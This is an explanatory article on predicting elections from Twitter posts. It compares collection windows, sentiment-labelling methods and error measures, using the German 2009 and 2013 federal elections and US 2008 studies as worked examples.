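# Predicting elections from Twitter sentiment: how the collection window and the labelling method change accuracy

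## How posts are turned into an election forecast

Election forecasting from Twitter means estimating vote shares from what people post about parties and candidates. The field began in 2010, when Tumasjan and colleagues reported that the number of posts naming each German party had closely tracked its share of the vote in 2009. Cost was part of the appeal. A telephone poll of a thousand people easily costs tens of thousands of dollars (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010, *From Tweets to Polls*), while many Twitter posts were public and easy to obtain. Some later forecasts were about as accurate as a poll and others missed by more than 20 points, partly because forecasters counted posts from different days and used different methods to decide whether a post was favourable.

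Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, renamed the site X in July 2023, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Twitter* (2023). Most of the research predates the change.

### Choosing and collecting the posts

A forecaster chooses the contenders, the keywords that will find posts about them, and the days to cover. The forecaster then collects the posts, labels each one as favourable or unfavourable, combines the labels into a score for each contender, and compares the scores with the vote. Some forecasters skip the labelling and just count the posts about each contender.

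The search keywords determine which posts are counted. For the 2008 US presidential election, O'Connor and colleagues searched for "obama" and "mccain". Joyce and Deng, in *Sentiment Analysis of Tweets for the 2016 US Presidential Election*, used the full names "Donald Trump" and "Hillary Clinton", which may miss a post that says only "Hillary". For Ireland's 2011 general election, Bermingham and Smeaton (2011), in *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results*, searched for the names and abbreviations of five parties plus the election's hashtag. They left out independents and minor parties, partly because people often referred to the minor parties by the name of their alliance. Leaving a party out raises the other parties' shares, since the shares must add up to 100%. Gayo-Avello (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter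 Data*, thought the choice of contenders was arguably the most important setting for any method that only counts posts.

Some posts name several parties, and the forecaster has to either count them for each party named or drop them. *A Bi-level assessment of Twitter in predicting the results of an election* (2022) tried both methods for the 2020 Delhi assembly election. It counted 91,700 posts that named at least one of three parties and 62,978 that named exactly one. The Bharatiya Janata Party had the most mentions in both counts, but the Aam Aadmi Party won the election.

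The collection window is the span of days whose posts count toward the forecast. In Gayo-Avello's survey of the early studies, some researchers started collecting one week before the vote, others months before, and one team three years before. Nearly all stopped on the eve of the election. A long window yields more posts, but *Twitter-based analysis of the dynamics of collective attention to political parties* (2015) argues that the early days add noise because users typically pay little attention to an election until the campaign starts. To address this, the paper averages each party's daily number of posts over the last two days before the vote, then the last three, and so on, and tracks how the ranking of the parties changes. Forecasters can learn which window length would have worked best only after the votes are in.

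Collecting posts used to be easy, but the data had gaps. Twitter's search interface returned posts from only the past few days and favoured users its algorithm rated as relevant. Its streaming interface delivered a sample of new posts as they appeared, so a researcher who started late could not use it to recover earlier posts.

Onizuka (2026) reports in *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?* that X has sharply restricted access since Musk's takeover and introduced subscriptions costing up to several thousand dollars. X now charges $0.005 for each post read and caps its pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month. At that price, the 32,578 posts that Bermingham and Smeaton collected would cost about $163. The roughly 7.7 million that Joyce and Deng collected would cost about $38,000, in the same price range as a telephone poll, and would use up more than two months' allowance.

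Many researchers then clean the text. *On the frontiers of Twitter data and sentiment analysis in election prediction* (Alvi, Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps: splitting a post into words, dropping very common words such as "the" and "of", and reducing words to their stems, so that "voted" and "voting" count as the same word. Dropping common words can distort a post's meaning, because some standard lists of words to drop include "not".

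Cleaning can also mean removing spam, propaganda and posts by people who cannot vote. None of the studies that Gayo-Avello surveyed had filtered out spam or propaganda, and only two had limited the posts they used to those from users in the area holding the election.

Demographic weighting corrects for the fact that Twitter users are not a cross-section of voters. Suppose people under 30 write 60% of the posts but cast 20% of the votes. Each of their posts would count as a third of a post, and each post by an older user would count as two. Users' ages are hard to determine because Twitter profiles had no field for age. In one study, Gayo-Avello matched users' full names and counties with public records and obtained ages for about 2,500 people.

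### Labelling the posts

The simplest way to label a post is to look for words on a fixed list, or lexicon. O'Connor and colleagues used one with about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. They called a post positive if it contained any positive word and negative if it contained any negative word. Joyce and Deng counted the positive and negative words in each post, subtracted one count from the other, and discarded ties. A post with two positive words and one negative word is therefore both positive and negative under the first rule, but only positive under the second. Word lists make crude mistakes. O'Connor and colleagues' list included the noun "will" as a positive word, and their program also matched the verb, which produced thousands of false positives.

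A classifier is a program that learns from examples which words go with which label. In the version trained on hand labels, people label some of the posts, and the program uses those examples to label the rest. Joyce and Deng used a common type called Naive Bayes, which calculates how often each word occurs in the posts marked positive and in those marked negative. For a new post, it multiplies each label's overall frequency by the frequencies of the post's words under that label, then picks the label with the larger product. It is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent of the others.

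People disagree about posts too, so researchers who use hand labels often report annotator agreement: how often people labelling the same posts agree, corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two people, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 posts and agree on 80, and each of them calls 70 of the posts unfavourable. They would be expected to agree on 58% of posts by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bermingham and Smeaton had nine annotators and used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for larger groups. Alpha was 0.478, calculated on the 3.5% of items that two people had labelled. The annotators had received detailed guidelines and discussed sample posts beforehand,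 so a figure that low suggests the posts themselves were hard to judge.

Labelling posts by hand is slow, but a classifier can learn from automatic labels instead. Joyce and Deng labelled posts using hashtags that seemed to show which candidate the user supported. They counted any post with "#imwithher" as positive if it named Clinton and as negative if it named Trump. This method produces far more training examples for the same effort, but it assumes that users mean the hashtag sincerely, which is wrong when someone uses it to mock.

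Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can label a post from a written instruction without any training examples. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of their uses across academic disciplines, lists work in which ChatGPT-4 labelled political Twitter messages better than experts and crowd workers did.

### Adding the posts up

Bermingham and Smeaton give formulas for the two shares that appear most often in this research. Written for a contender A, they are:

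mention share of A = posts naming A / sum of the posts naming each contender

positive share of A = favourable posts about A / favourable posts about all contenders

Both are percentages that add up to 100 across the contenders, so a forecaster can read them directly as predicted vote shares. O’Connor and colleagues used a different score, which they calculated afresh each day:

ratio for A = favourable posts about A / unfavourable posts about A

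The daily ratio jumps about a great deal. To smooth it they replaced each day's value with a moving average, the mean of the last k days:

MA(t) = (x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−k+1)) / k

where x(t) is the ratio on day t. If the ratio is 1, 4 and 1 on three successive days, the three-day average on the last of them is 2. A larger k gives a calmer line that is slower to register a change of opinion.

These scores can put different candidates ahead. Suppose candidate A has 600 favourable and 400 unfavourable posts and candidate B has 300 and 100, with no neutral posts and none that name both. A leads on share of mentions, with 1,000 of 1,400 (71%), and on share of favourable posts, with 600 of 900 (67%). But B leads on the ratio of favourable to unfavourable posts, which is 3.0 for B and 1.5 for A. The scores differ because both shares depend partly on how many posts mention a candidate, while the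 ratio depends only on the tone of those posts.

Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, used another formula, for races between two candidates, which treats an attack on one as support for the other:

support for A = (favourable to A + unfavourable to B) / all favourable and unfavourable posts

With the same posts this gives (600 + 100) / 1,400, a dead heat.

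The usual way to score a forecast is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares:

MAE = (|p₁ − v₁| + |p₂ − v₂| + … + |pₙ − vₙ|) / n

Here p is a contender's predicted share, v is the actual share and n is the number of contenders. If A wins by 55% to 45%, the mention share is too high for A and too low for B by 16.4 points each, so its MAE is 16.4 points.

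| Score | A | B | Who leads | MAE if A wins 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention share | 71.4% | 28.6% | A | 16.4 |
| Positive share | 66.7% | 33.3% | A | 11.7 |
| Two-candidate formula | 50.0% | 50.0% | Neither | 5.0 |
| Ratio of positive to negative | 1.5 | 3.0 | B | None, since it is not a vote share |

The formula with the smallest error is the one that failed to pick a winner.

The collection window can matter as much as the formula. If 500 of A's posts and 50 of B's came on a single day, after a gaffe by A, a window that excludes that day leaves 500 posts for A and 350 for B. With no change in voters' preferences, A's mention share falls from 71% to 59%, and the MAE falls from 16.4 to 3.8.

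### What researchers mean by accuracy

Researchers in this field use "accuracy" for several measures, and a method can do well on one but badly on another. One is the percentage of individual posts that a program labels as a person would. Bermingham and Smeaton's classifier scored 65% when choosing between positive, negative and neutral. Labelling every post neutral would have scored 50%.

O'Connor and colleagues did not worry much about errors on single posts, because they expected the errors to cancel out over a large number of them. Errors cancel out only if they do not favour one side, and the researchers conceded in a footnote that errors might vary by group, for instance if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse. In the example above, a program that finds 90% of A's favourable posts but only half of B's would put A's positive share at 78% instead of 67%, however many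 posts were collected.

Accuracy can also mean how closely the Twitter score follows polls over time. Researchers measure this by calculating the correlation between the daily score and a series of polls, which is 1 when their changes are always proportional and in the same direction, and 0 when they have no linear relation. O'Connor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between Gallup's poll of economic confidence and the 15-day average of the ratio for posts containing "jobs". A score can be highly correlated with polls and still be far above or below them. If a candidate polls at 44%, 45% and 46% on three days and the Twitter score is 70%, 72% and 74%, the correlation is 1 even though the score is always at least 26 points too high. Joyce and Deng tested their 2016 scores against polls in this way, so their correlations don't measure error in predicting the vote.

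Matching the final vote is a separate test, which Bermingham and Smeaton call result forecasting, and MAE is the measure used for it. Professional polls typically have an MAE of 2 to 3 points, according to Gayo-Avello and colleagues. Much of the Twitter research is not strictly forecasting, though. Gayo-Avello found that the researchers in the 2013 survey had all written up their predictions after the election, so they could have chosen, even unintentionally, the window or formula that happened to fit the result.

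MAE is also hard to compare between elections, because it depends on how many small parties are counted. A forecast that is 5 points out for each of two large parties has an MAE of 5. Add three tiny parties that it gets almost exactly right, and the MAE drops to about 2. Gayo-Avello therefore proposed comparing each forecast with a last-result baseline, which repeats the vote shares of the previous election. The baseline uses no posts, so a Twitter method that does worse has added nothing useful. In Singapore's 2011 general election, a forecast from mention counts had an MAE of 5.23 points, compared with 3.36 for the baseline. Singapore bans polls before elections, so there was little else to compare the forecast with. The baseline gives no forecast for a new party, or for a coalition that has formed or broken up since the last vote.

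Some researchers report only whether they predicted the winner, which is much easier than predicting vote shares. Gayo-Avello and colleagues tested mention counts and a word list on six US Senate races in 2010, and each method picked three winners, the number expected by chance. Sitting members of Congress win re-election about 85% of the time, so predicting a win for the incumbent is usually correct and requires no Twitter data. A method can also pick the right winner but badly misjudge the vote share. Mention counts gave Rand Paul 95% of the vote in Kentucky, where he won with 56%. In California, the word list was off by only about 6 points but picked the wrong candidate.

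Accuracy also depends on whether the forecast is for the national race or for each state. Gayo-Avello's scores for 2008 correctly pointed to a national victory for Barack Obama, but they also pointed to a victory in Texas, which he lost.

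## Germany 2009 and 2013: the same method with different dates

Germany elected a new parliament on 27 September 2009. Chancellor Angela Merkel had governed for four years with the Social Democrats (SPD) and hoped to govern next with the Free Democrats (FDP), a smaller liberal party. Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) run in every state except Bavaria, where their sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), runs. The Left and the Greens held the other seats. The forecast that started this field covered these six parties, and other researchers soon repeated it with different collection dates and a seventh party. When some of them applied the same method to the 2013 federal election, the error was several times larger.

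### The original forecast

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 posts from 13 August to 19 September 2009 naming one of the six parties or their prominent politicians. They based the forecast only on the roughly 70,000 posts that named a party. Those posts contained 102,666 mentions, because a post that named three parties counted once for each. To compare votes with mentions, they recalculated each party's vote share as if only the six had stood.

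The parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes, and the MAE was 1.65 points. The largest error was for the Greens, who had 8.0% of the mentions and 11.4% of the vote. The last polls by six research institutes had MAEs of 1.1 to 1.7 points, so counting posts was about as accurate as the worst of them. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that the number of posts naming a party plausibly reflected its vote share, and that Twitter was "a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment".

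They analysed sentiment separately and did not use it in the forecast. For this they used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists for categories such as anger, money and tentativeness. They joined all the posts about a politician or party into one text, machine-translated it from German into English, and calculated what percentage of the words fell into each of 12 categories. They compared these profiles with press reports and with the parties' political positions. For example, posts about Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, contained more tentative words than posts about other politicians, and he was sending mixed signals about coalition partners at the time. The profiles of the CDU and CSU were very similar. But because the program treated all the posts about a party as one document, it could not separate favourable comments from unfavourable ones.

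*Election forecasts with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the paper, states that the number of mentions measures attention, or "buzz", and not sentiment. In the data, a post saying it was only a matter of time until the SPD dissolved counted as one mention of the SPD, just as a post urging people to choose the FDP counted as one mention of the FDP.

Tumasjan and colleagues reported several reasons to doubt that such a count would match the vote. About 4% of the users wrote more than 40% of the posts. Accounts with "CDU" or "SPD" in their names devoted more than 80% of their posts to their own party. A survey of German Twitter users two months after the election found that 64% were men and 67% had a university degree. They explained the match by saying that Twitter works somewhat like a financial market: users pass on useful posts and follow reliable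 accounts, so the total can be accurate even if the users are not typical voters. They left this explanation for later researchers to test.

### The same election with other dates

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the forecast with posts they collected themselves. They found 178,825 mentions of the six parties over the same 38 days, 74% more than the original study. They could not explain the difference because Tumasjan and colleagues had not described their collection method in detail.

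| Party | Vote share | Mention share, Tumasjan and colleagues | Mention share, Jungherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0% | 30.1% | 28.6% |
| SPD | 24.5% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| FDP | 15.5% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| The Left | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% |
| Greens | 11.4% | 8.0% | 14.2% |
| CSU | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

The new posts, which came from the same days as the original ones, gave a slightly better MAE of 1.51 points. Jungherr and colleagues took this as a sign that the two collections were similar enough for their other results to apply to both. Yet the two sets of mention shares differ by 2.18 points on average, which is more than either differs from the vote. The Greens' share was 3.3 points too low in the original posts and 2.8 points too high in the new ones, while the SPD's went from 2.2 points too high to 1.9 points too low. Since some of the errors ran in opposite directions,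 the similarity of the two MAEs may be partly luck.

Jungherr and colleagues then extended the window to election day. In separate runs, they kept the original end date and moved the start date later by one to five weeks, a week at a time. The table adds the length of each window and how far its average day was from the vote.

| Posts counted | Days | Average days before the vote | MAE | SPD's error | Greens' error |
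|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September | 46 | 22.5 | 2.13 | 2.21 | 3.31 |
| 13 August to 19 September | 38 | 26.5 | 1.51 | 1.90 | 2.81 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 23 | 1.62 | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 19.5 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 2.93 |
| 3 September to 19 September | 17 | 16 | 1.90 | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| 10 September to 19 September | 10 | 12.5 | 2.17 | 1.82 | 3.38 |
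| 17 September to 19 September | 3 | 9 | 3.34 | 4.43 | 6.51 |

Every later start date made the forecast worse, and the three-day window had more than twice the error of the original window. Only the 38-day and 31-day windows were as accurate as the polls. Even the worst window did better than the last-result baseline, whose error Gayo-Avello put at 3.75 points for this election.

These runs cannot show that longer windows are better, because starting later both shortens the window and moves it closer to the vote. The error could have grown because there were fewer days to average over, or because posts from mid-September matched the vote less well than posts from August. To separate the two effects, a researcher could slide a window of fixed length, say ten days, through the campaign, then vary the window's length while keeping its midpoint fixed.

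The 46-day window was the longest, but four shorter windows had smaller errors, so extra days don't always help. It also doesn't fit a simple rule about closeness to the vote, because the 24-day and 17-day windows were closer on average and had smaller errors. The last eight days seem to have pulled the mention shares away from the result, possibly because the window included election day and picked up reactions to the result after voting had ended.

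The Greens' error was between 2.5 and 3.4 points in every window of ten days or more, but 6.5 points in the three-day window from 17 to 19 September. Jungherr and colleagues published the size of these errors but not their direction. If mentions still overstated the Greens in the three-day window, as they did over 38 days, the party had about 18% of the mentions, compared with 11.4% of the vote. The Greens and the SPD together accounted for more than half of the total error in the three-day window. The Left's error was at most 0.53 points in all seven windows.

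The best window also depended on the party. The Greens' error was smallest for the window starting on 3 September, the SPD's for the one starting on 27 August, and the CDU's for the original dates.

The original dates gave the smallest MAE of the seven windows. Tumasjan and colleagues did not explain why they chose those dates, though the low error alone is not evidence that they chose them for that reason. The window opened on a Thursday and closed on a Saturday eight days before the vote, and Jungherr and colleagues found nothing in the campaign that made either day significant. Anyone using the method in the next election had no rule for choosing the days.

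### The Pirate Party

Jungherr and colleagues also added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had strong support online. It received 34.8% of all mentions, nearly twice the share of the second-placed CDU (18.6%). On election day it won 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven parties. The MAE rose from 1.51 to more than 9 points.

Because shares add up to 100%, the Pirates' excess of 32.7 points also made the other six parties' shares too low by about the same amount in total. The excess therefore counts twice in the MAE and contributes about 9.3 points to it (2 × 32.7 / 7).

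According to Snurb's (2013) notes on a conference talk, *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*, Andreas Jungherr later attributed the Pirates' prominence to the kind of people who used Twitter in Germany at the time. That fits the survey of young, educated and mostly male users that Tumasjan and colleagues cited. It is harder to reconcile with their theory that Twitter users weigh information like traders, because a market forecast that gave the Pirates a third of the vote would have been badly wrong.

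Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the objection that leaving out the Pirates was reasonable because everybody knew the party would not enter parliament. They replied that if Tumasjan and colleagues had a rule for leaving parties out, they should have explained it so that others could apply it to other elections. They added that if Tumasjan and colleagues knew the Pirates had no chance, they probably knew it from polls, in which case the forecast was not an independent alternative to polls.

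Tumasjan and colleagues described the six parties in their study as those represented in parliament. That can serve as a rule, and a forecaster can apply it before the election without looking at a poll. But it gives every new party zero votes, however well the party is doing. It also limits the claim that the number of posts reflects a party's vote share to established parties. Later researchers did little to test the choice of parties, since Gayo-Avello found that everyone who replicated the method had left out minor parties.

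### The published reply

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) replied with *Where there is a sea there are pirates*, in the journal that had carried the criticism. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, summarises two of their arguments: that Twitter should complement polls, not replace them, and that the forecast was not the original paper's main finding. He found neither convincing and thought they were toning down their earlier conclusions. He also pointed out that the original paper had "predicting elections with Twitter" in its title.

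The first argument was not new, since Tumasjan and colleagues had already suggested in 2010 that Twitter might complement polls. The second has some basis, because only one of their three research questions was about predicting the result. The others were whether people used Twitter to discuss politics and whether posts reflected political sentiment.

Neither argument makes the forecast more reliable. A method that complements polls still has to give the forecaster information that the polls do not. If a party has a third of all mentions and the forecaster needs a poll to find out whether it is heading for 33% of the vote or 2%, most of the information comes from the poll. Calling the forecast a secondary finding also does not help anyone decide which days to count.

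### The 2013 election

Jungherr and Schoen returned to the question with two other researchers in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (2016), which covers the federal election of 22 September 2013. They bought posts from a data company for the 84 days from 1 July to election day and kept those by users who had set Twitter's menus to German, which left 1.39 million posts by 98,149 people. About 345,000 of these named at least one of eight parties: the six in parliament, the Pirates, and Alternative for Germany (AfD), a new party critical of the euro.

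They tested simple counts and three ways of finding favourable posts. In the first, people read a sample of 6,479 posts, about 1% of the party mentions after removing reposts, and labelled each as positive, negative or neutral towards the party. The second was the Hopkins–King method, which estimates the proportion of posts in each category without needing to label every post correctly. The third relied on a German habit of adding a plus or minus sign to a party's hashtag, as in "#cdu+" or "#cdu-".

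| Forecast for 2013 | MAE |
|---|---|
| Polls | 1.07 |
| Last-result baseline (without the AfD) | 3.58 |
| Mention share, party names | 7.36 |
| Mention share, hashtags | 9.68 |
| Positive share, hand labels | 13.08 |
| Positive share, Hopkins–King method | 14.79 |
| Positive share, plus-sign hashtags | 16.77 |

Every Twitter forecast did worse than repeating the 2009 result. Hand labels gave a smaller error than either automatic method, but with all three methods, using each party's share of positive tweets gave a larger error than counting every mention. The main reason is that supporters of the AfD and the Pirates were unusually active. All three methods overstated each of these parties by at least 20 points.

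The plus and minus hashtags show how this happened. Users posted 23,154 positive hashtags about the Pirates and 2,261 negative ones. For the CDU, which won the most votes, they posted 3,133 positive and 13,143 negative. The AfD's 24,845 positive hashtags came from 1,010 people, about 25 each. Labelling posts by hand can correct a program's misreadings but not the skew in which voters chose to post, so a more accurate classifier would have done little to improve this forecast.

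Counting users instead of posts did not make the predictions much more accurate. Jungherr and colleagues calculated the percentage of users who mentioned each party and got an MAE of 21 points. That figure is misleading because many users mentioned several parties, so the percentages added up to far more than 100%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% lowers the MAE to about 7.7 points, close to the result for ordinary mention share. A few users posting very often therefore cannot be the main explanation for the error in mention share.

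Leaving out the new and minor parties would not have helped either. Applied to the published 2013 counts, the 2009 rule includes only the six parties in the outgoing parliament. With vote shares recalculated for those six, the MAE is again about 7.7 points, compared with 1.65 in the original forecast. The FDP and the CDU have similar shares of the mentions (21.9% and 21.2%), but the FDP has 5.4% of the votes and the CDU has 38.3%. The Pirates had exposed a weakness in the method in 2009, but in 2013 it also failed for the established parties.

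Counting mentions of candidates' names instead would have been less accurate. Jungherr and colleagues estimated that predicting the CDU's vote from mentions of Merkel would have overstated it by roughly 40 points.

They also checked whether the choice of dates caused the error by calculating a separate forecast from each day's posts. The error fluctuated from day to day, and they concluded that no other time span would have improved the forecast. Single days are not quite the right test, because daily errors can cancel out over a longer window, but the errors for the largest parties did not. The trend line for the CDU and CSU's joint mention share stayed close to 19% throughout the campaign, while the two parties polled at around 40%, a gap too large for any choice of days to close.

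### Attention and support

Jungherr and colleagues argue that mentions measure how much attention a party is getting, not how much support it has. Attention can coincide with support, for instance when a clear favourite gets most of the coverage, but people also post about scandals, gaffes and defeats. A pollster asks everyone the same question about how they would vote, whereas Twitter users respond to whatever they have just seen on television or read online.

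They criticised earlier researchers for testing only half of what a valid measure requires. Those researchers had checked whether Twitter scores agreed with votes or polls, but not whether the scores were measuring something else that sometimes agrees with votes. In 2013 the evidence suggested that they were measuring attention. Hashtag mentions of the CDU, CSU and SPD rose sharply on 1 September, the day of the televised debate between the candidates for chancellor. Mentions of the FDP rose sharply on 15 September, when it unexpectedly failed to win any seats in the Bavarian state election. They stayed high during the last week as people speculated that it would fail nationally too, which it did. The forecast treated all those posts as a sign of support for the FDP.

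Attention of this kind makes any collection window unstable. A mention share is an average of the daily shares, but busy days count for more, because each day's weight is its number of mentions. Suppose a window contains N mentions in total and a party's share of them is s. Adding one more day, with n mentions and a share of d for that party, changes the party's share by

change = n / (N + n) × (d − s)

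In a hypothetical campaign that normally produces 1,000 mentions a day, a party gets 15% of them. One day it loses a state election, the total jumps to 10,000, and the party gets 40%. Adding that day to a 38-day window raises the party's share by 5.2 percentage points, while adding it to a three-day window raises it by 19.2 points. This could explain why the shortest window in 2009 had the largest error, although Jungherr and colleagues did not trace that error to any particular event.

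On its busiest day in 2013, the FDP appeared in 18,465 posts, compared with 434 on a typical day. That one day accounted for almost a quarter of the party's mentions over 84 days.

A longer window reduces the effect of any single event but can't remove it. Tumasjan and colleagues noted that the number of posts grew as the election approached, as it did again in 2013. The last few days therefore dominate even a long window, and the result depends heavily on whether they are included. Averaging the daily shares would give each day equal weight, so one busy day couldn't outweigh weeks of quiet ones, but posts about a defeat would still count in the losing party's favour.

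Mentions did not follow the polls over time, either. The correlation between a party's daily mention share and its polling on the same day ranged from −0.11 to 0.20, and shifting the comparison by up to four days in either direction made little difference. Mention shares also varied far more than polls did. For the FDP, the variance of the daily mention share was 44 times that of its polling. Between July and election day, the Greens' polling fell by about 4.5 points, while their share of hashtag mentions rose by nearly 3 points.

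These correlations are weaker evidence than the errors in predicting the vote. As Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge, the campaign was uneventful and most parties' polling barely moved, so there was little change for a Twitter score to track. Some of the movement in the polls was probably random error, which no Twitter score could be expected to match.

They also accept that a single election in a country where few people used Twitter can't show that mentions never match support. They expect better results where the parties that dominate online also win the most votes. That was roughly true of the six parties in 2009 and clearly untrue in 2013, when the FDP had more mentions than the CDU but about a seventh of its votes. Before an election, a forecaster would need polls to know which case applied.

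## United States 2008 and 2010: why labelling errors do not cancel out

The German forecasters mostly counted posts regardless of tone. In the United States, researchers tried to separate praise from criticism with word lists, which mislabelled many posts. Some expected the errors to cancel out in a large enough sample, but they cancel only under narrow conditions.

### Twitter sentiment and the polls

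O'Connor and colleagues compared the daily ratio of positive to negative messages in a billion Twitter posts from 2008 and 2009 with telephone polls. For posts containing "obama" in 2009, the 15-day average of the ratio correlated at 0.725 with the president's job approval in Gallup's daily poll. Both the ratio and the approval rating declined for most of the year.

The method failed for the 2008 election, where the correlation with Obama's support in the polls was −0.08. The ratios for Obama and John McCain tended, slightly, to rise and fall together, although posts about one might be expected to become less favourable as posts about the other became more so. Obama's polling was more closely correlated with the number of posts than with their tone. The correlation was 0.79 for the 15-day average number of posts containing "obama", but it was also 0.74 for the number containing "mccain".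 O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both counts measured the amount of election news, most of which was good for Obama.

The results also depended on the smoothing and the keywords. The correlation between "jobs" posts and Gallup's economic confidence poll rose from 0.72 with a 7-day average to 0.79 with a 30-day average, using the best time shift for each. With a 15-day average and no shift, "job" and "economy" posts had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.07. Adding posts to the poll's earlier values barely improved forecasts of economic confidence a month ahead, raising their correlation with the actual figures from 0.804 to 0.810.

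Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, repeated the "jobs" analysis with posts from another archive. Their correlation with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index was 0.65, almost the same as the original 0.64. It fell to 0.00 when they subtracted negative posts from positive ones and divided by all posts, instead of dividing positive by negative. Job advertisements correlated with the index at 0.71, while posts about news and politics, which should have been more relevant, correlated at 0.17. The correlation for all "jobs" posts was 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010 and 0.54 in 2011. They found no evidence that the original relationship was more than chance, but did not test the approval or election results.

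O'Connor and colleagues expected the word list's mistakes to cancel out over many posts, so they regarded it as merely "a noisy measurement instrument" despite its high error rate. But they also cited Hopkins and King's finding that programs designed to label single documents well can get the share of documents in each category wrong.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose every post is either favourable or unfavourable to a candidate, and p is the true share of favourable posts. The hit rate is the proportion of favourable posts that a program labels favourable. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of unfavourable posts that it labels favourable by mistake. The share that the program reports is then

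measured share = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives this formula for any program that labels items one at a time and counts the labels. The formula applies to word lists, trained classifiers and labels taken from hashtags.

If 500 of 1,000 posts are favourable, a classifier with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 finds 350 of them and misses 150. It also labels 150 of the 500 unfavourable posts as favourable, which exactly offsets the misses. The measured favourable share is therefore 50%, which is correct even though the classifier got 300 posts wrong.

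A second classifier has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35. It finds 475 of the favourable posts and wrongly adds 175 unfavourable ones, which puts the favourable share at 65%. It labels 80% of posts correctly, compared with 70% for the first classifier, but its estimate is 15 points too high.

| Classifier | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy when p = 50% | Measured share when p = 50% | Measured share when p = 60% |
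|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% | 54% |
| Lopsided errors | 0.95 | 0.35 | 80% | 65% | 71% |

Equal error rates cancel out only when opinion is evenly split. If 600 of the 1,000 posts are favourable, the classifier that mislabels 30% of each group misses 180 favourable posts and wrongly adds only 120, because there are more favourable posts to get wrong. The measured share is 54% instead of 60%, and a 20-point lead shrinks to 8 points. With these error rates, the measured share is always 60% closer to one half than the true share.

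*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias to the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The errors cancel when these numbers are equal, and collecting more posts does not make them equal. With 1,000 posts and a true share of 60%, the classifier with equal error rates would usually report a share within 3 points of 54%. With 100,000 posts, it would usually report one within 0.3 points of 54%, so the forecaster would be more confident in the wrong answer.

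O'Connor and colleagues' argument works better for their own purpose, following polls over time. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, a 10-point rise in the true share appears as a 4-point rise with the even classifier and a 6-point rise with the lopsided one. Each classifier shrinks changes by a constant factor, so the measured share still correlates perfectly with the true share. But the rates may change. If a debate sets off a wave of sarcasm and the lopsided classifier's false-alarm rate rises from 0.35 to 0.45, its measured share goes from 65% to 70% with no change in opinion.

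Labelling errors made by language models can also fail to cancel out. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which the treatment had a true effect of 1.0 on harmful side effects. The estimated effect was 0.62 when the labels had random errors, but 0.37 when the labels were more accurate overall but undercounted side effects among treated patients. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such errors can bias results even when accuracy and annotator agreement are high.

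### Seven states in 2008

Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, tried to predict the 2008 presidential vote in individual states. The title refers to a magazine whose 1936 poll of its readers, car owners and people listed in the telephone directory wrongly predicted a landslide defeat for Franklin Roosevelt. Gayo-Avello collected about 250,000 posts by 20,000 users in California, Texas and six swing states, then dropped Montana because it had only 105 users. The collection ran from 1 June to 11 November, a week after the vote, although a later survey by Gayo-Avello gives the end date as 3 November, the day before the election.

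Gayo-Avello counted each user once, however often they posted. The word-list method labelled each post by whether it had more positive or negative words, then assigned the user to the candidate with the better score. He checked these guesses against about 2,000 people who had declared their vote on election day with the hashtag "#twitvote". Of these, 86.6% had voted for Obama.

He compared four methods with random guesses made in the same proportions as the declared votes. "Vote & Flip" also uses a word list but accounts for negations such as "not". "Semantic orientation" scores phrases by how they are used in posts from people who had stated their voting intentions.

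| Method | Accuracy | Precision for Obama | Precision for McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 76.8% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Word list | 61.9% | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Most-mentioned candidate | 50.7% | 82.4% | 7.8% |
| Vote & Flip | 50.6% | 92.7% | 10.7% |
| Semantic orientation | 36.7% | 92.3% | 15.6% |

Precision is the proportion of a program's labels for one candidate that are correct. The word list's precision was 88.8% for Obama and 17.7% for McCain. Random guessing was nearly as precise for both candidates and more accurate overall. Gayo-Avello chose the word list because it had the highest accuracy of the four methods and the highest precision for McCain.

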